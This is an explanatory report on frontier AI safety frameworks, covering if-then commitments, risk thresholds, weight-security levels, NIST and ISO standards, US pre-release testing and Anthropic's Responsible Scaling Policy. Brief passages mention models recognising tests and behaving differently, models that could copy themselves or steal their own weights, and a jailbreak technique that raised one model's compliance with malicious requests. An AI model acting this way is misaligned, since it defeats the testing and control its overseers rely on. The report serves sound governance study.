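# Preventing Hazards Before Release: Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and Standards

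## Acting before release and correcting afterwards

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models sets out which severe harms it tests for and what it will do if a model could cause them. These harms include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over AI research. Twelve companies had published such a document by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Standards bodies and some legislators have written rules with the same aim.

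Software companies mostly release a product, watch what goes wrong, and then patch, restrict or withdraw it, with the courts as a backstop. Under a safety framework, the developer looks for certain hazards earlier and has protections ready before release. Both approaches have drawbacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

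### Hazards, risks and thresholds

The basic terms come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A model that can help someone grow a pathogen is therefore a hazard from the day it finishes training. The risk depends on how many people have access to it, how many of them want a weapon, and what other obstacles they face. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a similar distinction for AI, using "incidents" for actual harm and "hazards" for potential harm.

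A safeguard, which many developers call a "mitigation", is a measure that lowers risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working, and some always remains. ISO/IEC therefore defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It ties the tolerable level to "the current values of society", which gives an AI developer little to measure against.

The same guide puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions to users, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. AI developers have trouble following that order. The nearest equivalent of safe design would be a model that never learned the dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) lists the obstacles: developers may not find all the relevant text, they must remove it before a costly training run, and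 removing it may weaken the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. So most of the measures the frameworks require are guards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, limiting access and protecting it against theft.

Deciding when a model needs such protection takes a threshold, and three kinds are in use.

- A computing-power threshold counts the calculations that went into training. The figure exists before anyone has tested the model, which makes it a handy first filter, but it is only a proxy. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and a count of initial training misses those.
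- A capability threshold describes something the model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known weapon. Developers can test for it, though ability alone does not settle how much harm will follow.
- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, for instance a maximum yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people. That is closest to what anyone cares about and the hardest to measure, since it calls for estimates of how many attackers exist and how often they would succeed.

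The labels vary in meaning between documents. Bengio and colleagues use "risk threshold" for any limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. They say factors such as capabilities, impact, computing power and reach can determine this limit.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. The Carnegie Endowment paper gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to build them. Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, works through one case from start to finish.

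The developer begins by identifying a threat. In Karnofsky's example, an AI model does the job of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and even fewer also want to make them, so a model that gave anyone this expertise would increase the number of possible attackers.

The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, comes next. The model crosses it if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

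The first difficulty is testing. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacks the model. Researchers can't run that experiment, but they can approximate it with a harmless pathogen that poses similar technical problems, or have a human expert give advice by chat to learn at which steps advice helps most. When Karnofsky was writing, the usual test was a set of questions about biology and chemistry, which is easier to run.

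Such questions are easier than coaching an attacker through months of laboratory work, so a model that fails them probably cannot do that coaching, but passing them does not show that it can. Developers therefore leave a safety buffer by acting when results suggest that a model is near the dangerous level, without waiting for proof that it has reached it. As a result, some models get safeguards they did not need. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards at release in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

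A buffer only covers errors no larger than the developer has foreseen. Poor prompting or missing tools during testing can hide an ability that a determined user would later bring out, and a model that has memorised similar questions can look more able than it is. Bengio and colleagues add that models have recently become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Once a model crosses the tripwire, Karnofsky's rule allows the developer to deploy it only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain a copy. To check the deployment condition, the developer has a "red team" attack the safeguards and accepts them only if the team fails to break through. If the developer cannot meet the conditions, it should neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice probably means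 pausing development once warning signs appear.

A full framework repeats this pattern across several domains, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the frameworks "nested if-then commitments".

### Safety cases and marginal risk

A threshold test checks for signs of danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to give a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it lacks dangerous capabilities, citing poor scores on relevant tasks. Once the model crosses the threshold, that argument no longer works, and the developer must show that its safeguards hold, using red-team results, monitoring records and proof of good security. A regulator could use the same document to decide on a release. At present, outsiders have little influence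 over that decision. Bengio and colleagues found no established pre-release mechanism for checking a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

Some developers base their arguments on marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The usual way to measure it is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. This approach is reasonable because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally helpful one is readily available. But if each developer uses its rivals' latest release as the baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk even as the total grows. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's framework, in the version that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, measures help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021.

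### Security levels

All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. A thief who copies them can remove the refusal training and run the model unmonitored, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the strength of attacker each can resist.

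| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop | Examples of measures at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
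| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but split over the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and defined it the most cautiously of the levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to hold. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers only the requirements that developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies cannot reach SL5 alone, because it needs counterintelligence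 support and secure sites that only governments have, and because each extra layer costs the company more while the benefit goes to society at large. A developer whose framework makes SL5 a condition of release therefore cannot meet that condition without help.

### Where correction works and where it fails

The case for correcting harms after release is strong when the harms are ordinary. Real users find problems that test designers didn't think of, and Bengio and colleagues concede that pre-release tests miss risks from new uses. A developer that waits for evidence also spares everyone the burden of guarding against dangers that never arrive. Karnofsky accepts this approach for harms that build up through many small incidents, which may be too hard to foresee. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests noticing these harms and reacting to them. If-then commitments are for the few discrete catastrophes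 where prevention is feasible.

Patching a model after release cannot reverse some harms, such as a pandemic, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once they have been published or stolen. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

A company that plans to react to the theft of its model may also not discover the theft until long afterwards. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years.

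Some models could cause harm before they are released, so checks that begin at the release date come too late for them. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help build bioweapons. The developer needs strong security before it can safely build such a model, and if it cannot prevent misuse, it should not deploy the model even to its own staff. The paper also considers models that can copy themselves and acquire resources, where the developer might need to guard against theft by the model itself.

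### A worked comparison

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that people make 1,000 attempts a month to misuse a newly released model for fraud, and that 2% succeed, or 20 a month. A developer that relies on correction takes three months to detect the pattern and patch it. A more cautious developer releases the same model with a safeguard that, from the first day, blocks 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded, leaving two successes a month.

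| Policy | Successes after 3 months | After 12 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, perfect patch at month 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| No safeguard, 90% patch at month 3 | 60 | 78 | 114 |
| 90% safeguard from day one, no later patch | 6 | 24 | 60 |
| 90% safeguard from day one, perfect patch at month 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Early protection allows 54 fewer successful misuses in the first three months. But after 30 months, a developer that installs an imperfect safeguard and then stops looking for faults will have allowed as much misuse as one that started with no safeguard and then fixed the fault completely. The row with the best result combines early protection with a complete fix later.

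The 90% figure also rests on the assumption that the safeguard stops skilled and unskilled attackers equally often. If it blocks 900 of the 1,000 attempts but the 20 competent ones are among the 100 that get through, it has achieved nothing. Attackers can also keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they get ten tries. If the tries were independent, a safeguard that stops about 93% of single attempts would produce that success rate.

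If a single success would be catastrophic, cutting the detection time from three months to one week would not help, because without a safeguard the first success comes on average at the fiftieth attempt, on the second day. With the 90% safeguard, it comes on average at the five-hundredth attempt, about two weeks in, and the chance of no success in three months is roughly 1 in 400. To reduce the chance of a catastrophe over those three months to 1%, the safeguard would have to stop all but one in 6,000 of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. A safeguard that looks excellent against fraud is therefore close to worthless here, and the developer needs a far better one, fewer people with access, or no release.

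False alarms count against the safeguard. Suppose it also screens a million legitimate requests a month and wrongly blocks 0.5% of them. That is 5,000 wrongful refusals for 18 prevented successes, or about 280 for each one.

An alarm that holds up the whole release costs more. Suppose a three-month delay forfeits $30 million in benefits. The delay is worth it if the probability that the alarm is genuine, multiplied by the harm averted, exceeds $30 million. Sixty frauds at $10,000 each come to $600,000, so even a genuine alarm about them could not justify the delay. For a $10 billion disaster, a probability of 0.3% would be enough. Karnofsky cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, and at that scale the break-even probability falls to about two in a million. For harms this large, a developer following this rule would stop almost any release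 on almost any suspicion, so the quality of the tests matters a great deal. METR warned in 2023 that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

Developers can combine the two approaches to some extent by releasing a model to a small group first, or by offering it only through an online service they control. Either way, they get some evidence from real use while they can still tighten the safeguards or switch the model off.

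### From METR's proposal to Seoul

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal in September 2023 after consulting several parties. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier. METR asked developers to state five things: the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections they would need, how they would test, how they would respond (including by pausing), and how outsiders could hold them to these commitments. It hoped to persuade both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought worry was premature, because each group could expect the tests to support its view.

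METR also foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones continued, so it proposed an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted the alternatives, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

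Governments took up the idea quickly. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each, and be prepared to pause. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, is voluntary but fairly specific about thresholds. Signatories promised to:

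- set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate;
- explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk;
- monitor how close a model is to breaching them;
- go on developing and deploying a model only if they assess that residual risk would stay below the threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all.

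The original signatories had until the next summit, in France, to publish their frameworks. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve frameworks had been published.

The text also let each company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone could tell when a model had breached them. Twenty-seven countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* found that nobody had yet published an authoritative, universally accepted set.

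## NIST and ISO standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. Its AI documents describe what a careful organisation would do, but following them is voluntary, and NIST does not license or regulate AI. A 2023 framework covers any AI system, and a 2024 supplement covers generative AI. Draft guidance on misuse, the closest of the three to a developer's safety framework, reached its second version in January 2025. None of these documents sets a limit on acceptable risk.

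Federal work on prevention has since shifted from written guidance towards testing. A small centre inside NIST tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. In 2026 the White House added a review process, whose rules it has kept secret.

### The four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, eight months before the first developer published a safety framework. It applies to organisations of any size in every sector. Its core consists of four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which NIST breaks down into 72 outcomes that an organisation should reach.

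A hypothetical company building a model to help laboratory scientists plan experiments would use the Govern function to decide who is responsible for risk, who may approve a release, how much scrutiny each system gets and how to retire a system safely. These policies cover the whole organisation at every stage, whereas the other functions apply to a particular system.

Under Map, the company writes down what the model is for, who will use it, which laws apply and who might be harmed if it goes wrong. For example, the company would note that an assistant able to plan experiments for a vaccine laboratory could also plan them for someone growing a pathogen. It also records its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims. By the end, it should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build the system.

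The Measure function covers testing. The company chooses its metrics, tests the model before release and regularly afterwards, and records the risks it cannot measure. Before deployment, it should be able to show that the system is safe, that the residual risk is within its tolerance, and that the system fails safely when a task is beyond it.

Under Manage, the company uses these results to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. It ranks the risks and chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each serious one. It also prepares for problems after release by setting up monitoring, a way to switch the system off, and plans for incident response and recovery.

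The framework therefore gives the company two formal opportunities to stop before release, first when it understands the context and again when it has test results. Whether it should stop depends on its risk tolerance.

### Who sets the tolerance, and when work should stop

NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organisation should follow whatever limits its sector, its profession or the law already imposes, and define a reasonable tolerance itself where none exist. NIST reasons that acceptable risk depends heavily on the use. An error rate that is acceptable in a film recommender would be intolerable in a system that doses patients. Tolerances also shift as technology and social norms change. Nobody has settled what level of risk is tolerable for catastrophic misuse of frontier models, and NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable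 where that question is unresolved.

NIST's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) contains the strongest passage on prevention. It states that if a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. A model could meet the last condition before anyone has used it, so the passage can call for halting development before release.

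Its practical force is limited, though, because NIST doesn't say what makes a risk catastrophic, what evidence would show that one is present, or who outside the company should check. Developers later tried to define that evidence by setting capability thresholds in their own frameworks, but the NIST text contains none.

NIST also acknowledges that early testing can establish little. Measurements of the same risk may differ between stages of development, and laboratory results may not match what happens in real use. People can game a metric or rely on it for purposes its designers never intended. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. It also warns that trying to eliminate risk altogether can be counterproductive, because it diverts scarce resources to the wrong problems. It asks providers to document residual risk so that users know what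 risks they are accepting.

The framework is under revision, according to a notice on the online chapter. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had asked NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those topics have little to do with thresholds or release decisions. NIST's AI topic page also lists a concept note for a version of the framework for critical infrastructure.

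### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST published the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. The profile remained in place after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It identifies twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including confident falsehoods, leaks of private data, and help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It suggests roughly 200 actions to address them.

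Several of these actions come close to an if-then commitment. Before developing a highly capable model, an organisation should have a plan for testing it periodically for weapons-related and offensive cyber abilities, and a policy for responding to the results. It should set minimum performance or assurance criteria and review them when deciding whether to release the model. The 2023 framework says that work should stop if the risk proves unacceptable, and the profile adds that the organisation should plan in advance how to halt development or deployment.

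The organisation still chooses the limits. According to the introduction reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, a profile follows "the requirements, risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user". Two companies can therefore apply the same profile and set different release criteria.

The profile's evidence on biological attacks is also out of date. In 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning an attack little more help than a search engine did. A year later, several developers could no longer rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help. A fixed limit based on the 2024 research might have been badly wrong, but a rule requiring continued testing would have remained valid.

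### Draft guidance on deliberate misuse

The Biden administration used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. The US AI Safety Institute, which the administration had set up inside NIST, published a first draft of guidance on such models, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024. The institute's second draft was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The guidance covers people who deliberately use a model to do harm, but not accidents or models that act against their developers' wishes.

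It has seven objectives, which follow a model from the planning stage to its use by the public.

| Objective | What the developer would do | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate misuse | List the likely attackers and their methods, and estimate from earlier models what the new one will be able to do | Before training |
| Plan for it | Decide what level of misuse risk is unacceptable and how to stay below it | Before training |
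| Prevent theft | Work out who might steal the model and match security to them | From training onwards |
| Measure the risk | Test for dangerous abilities and have red teams try to get round the safeguards | Before release |
| Manage the risk before deployment | Compare the measured risk with the limit, add safeguards, and release only if they suffice | Release decision |
| Respond to misuse after deployment | Watch for misuse, act on it, and make it safe for outside researchers to report faults | After release |
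| Be transparent | Publish information about the risks and how the developer handles them | Throughout |

Unlike the general framework, the first two objectives include a forecast made before the model exists. A developer can base this forecast on how abilities grew in earlier, smaller models. If it shows that the next model may be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, the developer can use the time during training to build safeguards and improve its security. A developer that doesn't assess this risk until the end of training has much less time, and by then a thief could already copy the weights.

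The deployment objective puts the burden on the developer to be satisfied about the risk before release. The first draft suggested leaving a margin between the estimated risk and the highest risk the developer would tolerate, and widening it when the harm would be worse or the estimate less certain. Company frameworks apply the same kind of safety buffer to test scores. Inconclusive test results therefore count against release under the draft's approach, although the developer still chooses the tolerance from which it measures the margin.

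After release, a developer has fewer options, but it can observe actual attempts at misuse instead of estimating how often people will try. If it hosts the model itself, it can ban accounts or tighten filters, so a mediocre pre-release assessment of a chatbot can be acceptable if the monitoring is good and the possible harm is modest. A developer that publishes the weights cannot recall them, so nearly all the protection has to come from the decision whether to release them.

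Commentators with different sympathies asked NIST to strengthen the later stages. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft as proactive and asked for a mechanism for reporting misuse after deployment. In its response to the first draft, the research institute IAPS asked NIST to reorder the objectives so that they ran from an assessment before training to an analysis after each incident. The second draft partly addressed these requests. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed its fuller detail on timing across a model's life and its advice for other companies in the supply chain.

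NIST took comments on that draft until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST appears not to have published a final version, and it is unclear whether it has formally dropped the guidance. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute that wrote the draft into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

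### CAISI's evaluations and testing agreements

CAISI has mainly tested particular models and worked on testing methods. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One of these models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek had already released the model's weights, so the evaluation came too late to prevent downloads, though it could still warn users.

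In January 2026 CAISI issued a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on running and reporting automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft does not cover when a developer should withhold a model. In July, NIST introduced an evaluation platform. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the platform. Exclusive data makes it less likely that models score well because they have memorised the questions.

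CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased leading models.

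Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what the model is able to do, and so what someone who stole it or bypassed its safeguards would gain, whereas a refusal shows only that the safeguards held that time. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use knowledge about weapons that they could not share with a company's ordinary staff.

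NIST describes the results as a way to inform government and encourage developers to make voluntary improvements, and does not mention any power to delay a release. The arrangement also depends on each company's continued willingness to take part. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

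*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that the department hired a director for CAISI in April and fired that person within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. By October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

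### The federal pre-release review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. One section gave officials 60 days to set up a pre-release review of the most capable models.

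The review starts with classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether the model reaches the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government to decide this while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get early access partly to help secure critical infrastructure.

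The period lasts at most thirty days and ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no consequence for a worrying result, and it rules out reading this section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that posed no cyber threat but could greatly help someone make a pathogen would not meet it, though CAISI might find the problem under its own agreements.

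Rozen's (2026) *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* reported that officials finished the process on schedule at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House official who confirmed this did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. Selected companies then got a briefing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that they still did not know how to start a review, how long one would take, who would see their models or what the government hoped to learn.

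The text has remained secret. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their complaint that the largest developers had seen the rules while most smaller and open-source developers had not. Companies can hardly prepare for rules they do not know, so secrecy makes the review less effective at preventing hazards as well as less fair. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text. In the latest known development, around the start of November, the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, despite a September agreement between them (The Information,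 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because published hacking tests would show adversaries what the government looks for and let developers train their models on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified benchmark but objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, though the process would take somewhat longer. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order does not provide.

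Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said in October that three senior CAISSI officials would report to the White House science adviser and the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money, and both outcomes are possible. In September, Trump had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without explaining how the government would monitor it.

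### ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

Companies that want outside recognition for their risk management usually turn to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish AI standards jointly. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance based on ISO's general approach to risk management, in which an organisation identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks, and explains how AI risks differ. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work.

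| | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | Voluntary framework | Guidance | Requirements |
| Can a company get a certificate? | No | No | Yes, for its management system |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
| Fixed limit on dangerous abilities? | No | No | No |

Whether an organisation can be certified against a standard depends on how the standard is worded. An auditor can check whether an organisation meets a requirement, such as the one in ISO/IEC 42001 to carry out and document AI risk assessments at planned intervals. Guidance is advice that an organisation may adapt, so it gives an auditor no fixed criteria to check.

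A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification hires a certification body, since ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. The auditors review the company's AI policy, division of responsibilities, risk assessments, and assessments of how a system could affect people and society. The company must also state which of the standard's 38 reference controls it applies and justify leaving out the rest. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained one.

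Such a certificate covers the management system within a stated scope. It does not certify any model as safe, and the auditors do not have to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They can ask whether the company assessed that risk by its own method and acted on the result. A company that sets lenient criteria and applies them faithfully may therefore pass the audit.

### Process standards and fixed limits

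Critics of ISO's older quality-management standard joke that a factory could be certified for making concrete lifejackets, provided it made them all to the same specification. Critics of AI process standards similarly object that a company can follow them and still accept a high level of risk. This objection is correct but incomplete. Suppose two companies have built equally capable models, and each estimates a 1-in-100 yearly chance that its model will contribute to a deadly outbreak. One had set its tolerance at 1 in 1,000, so it holds the model back. The other had set its tolerance at 1 in 20, so it releases the model. Both have mapped, measured and documented the risk and acted on their own criteria, but the second company puts the public in much greater danger.

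NIST asks for a "reasonable" tolerance and for work to stop when catastrophic risks are present. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that chooses a tolerance of 1 in 20 also decides whether it is reasonable.

The usual reply is that the science cannot yet support firmer standards. NIST itself found no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. In its comments on the first misuse draft, the Software & Information Industry Association asked NIST to recognise the limits of current measurement and to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) likewise describes frontier AI as exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

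Part of the difficulty with rare catastrophes is the number of tests required. If a rule allowed a safeguard to let through at most one in 6,000 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, testers would need to see it block about 18,000 such attacks in a row to be 95% confident that it complied. A safeguard that failed at exactly the permitted rate would have a (1 − 1/6,000)^18,000, or about 5%, chance of blocking them all. This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, but attackers learn from their failures and share what works. Even a perfect run would therefore be little evidence that the safeguard could block a method nobody had tried.

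Yet the two companies in the example agreed about the measurement. They disagreed about how much danger they may impose on other people, which better tests would not settle. Someone could set a limit on risk today and let the methods for estimating it improve later. Developers would then keep a wide margin while measurement is poor, as the misuse draft suggested, and wait if they could not tell whether they were within the limit. But if nobody can show that a model meets a strict limit, the rule could block harmless models along with dangerous ones, perhaps for years.

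A limit can also be useful without being a ban. Executive Order 14409 requires officials to set a threshold for cyber abilities despite the problems with testing, but crossing it only leads to a request for early access. If the NSA sets the threshold too low, a participating developer loses at most 30 days before its partners get the model. A rough test is good enough for a decision with such minor consequences. A ban on release needs much stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of it outweighs the drawbacks of delay.

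The scientific reply is strongest against precise numerical limits on risk that a regulator would enforce by blocking releases. It is weaker against thresholds that trigger closer inspection, and it does not justify keeping a company's risk tolerance or a government's test results from the public. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish what happens to the dummies and set national standards. If AI testing is too immature for such standards, publishing results is one of the main ways to improve it, because outsiders can find the errors. CAISI was publishing some test results until it stopped in 2026.

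## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

NIST and ISO leave each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first developer to publish its own limits, in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began as a commitment to stop training or deploying models if the required safeguards were not ready. Since February 2026, the policy has mainly required Anthropic to publish arguments about risk. It now firmly commits the company to hold back only in certain situations, which depend on what competitors are doing.

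Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as the latest.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduces AI Safety Levels and the duty to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards and makes both less prescriptive |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and splits the AI research threshold in two |
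| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the policy around Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets a body of outside trustees request external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel weapons |
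| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again, and lets Anthropic show the unredacted Risk Report to fewer staff |

### Safety levels and the duty to pause

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered more capable ones that needed stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic described both in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

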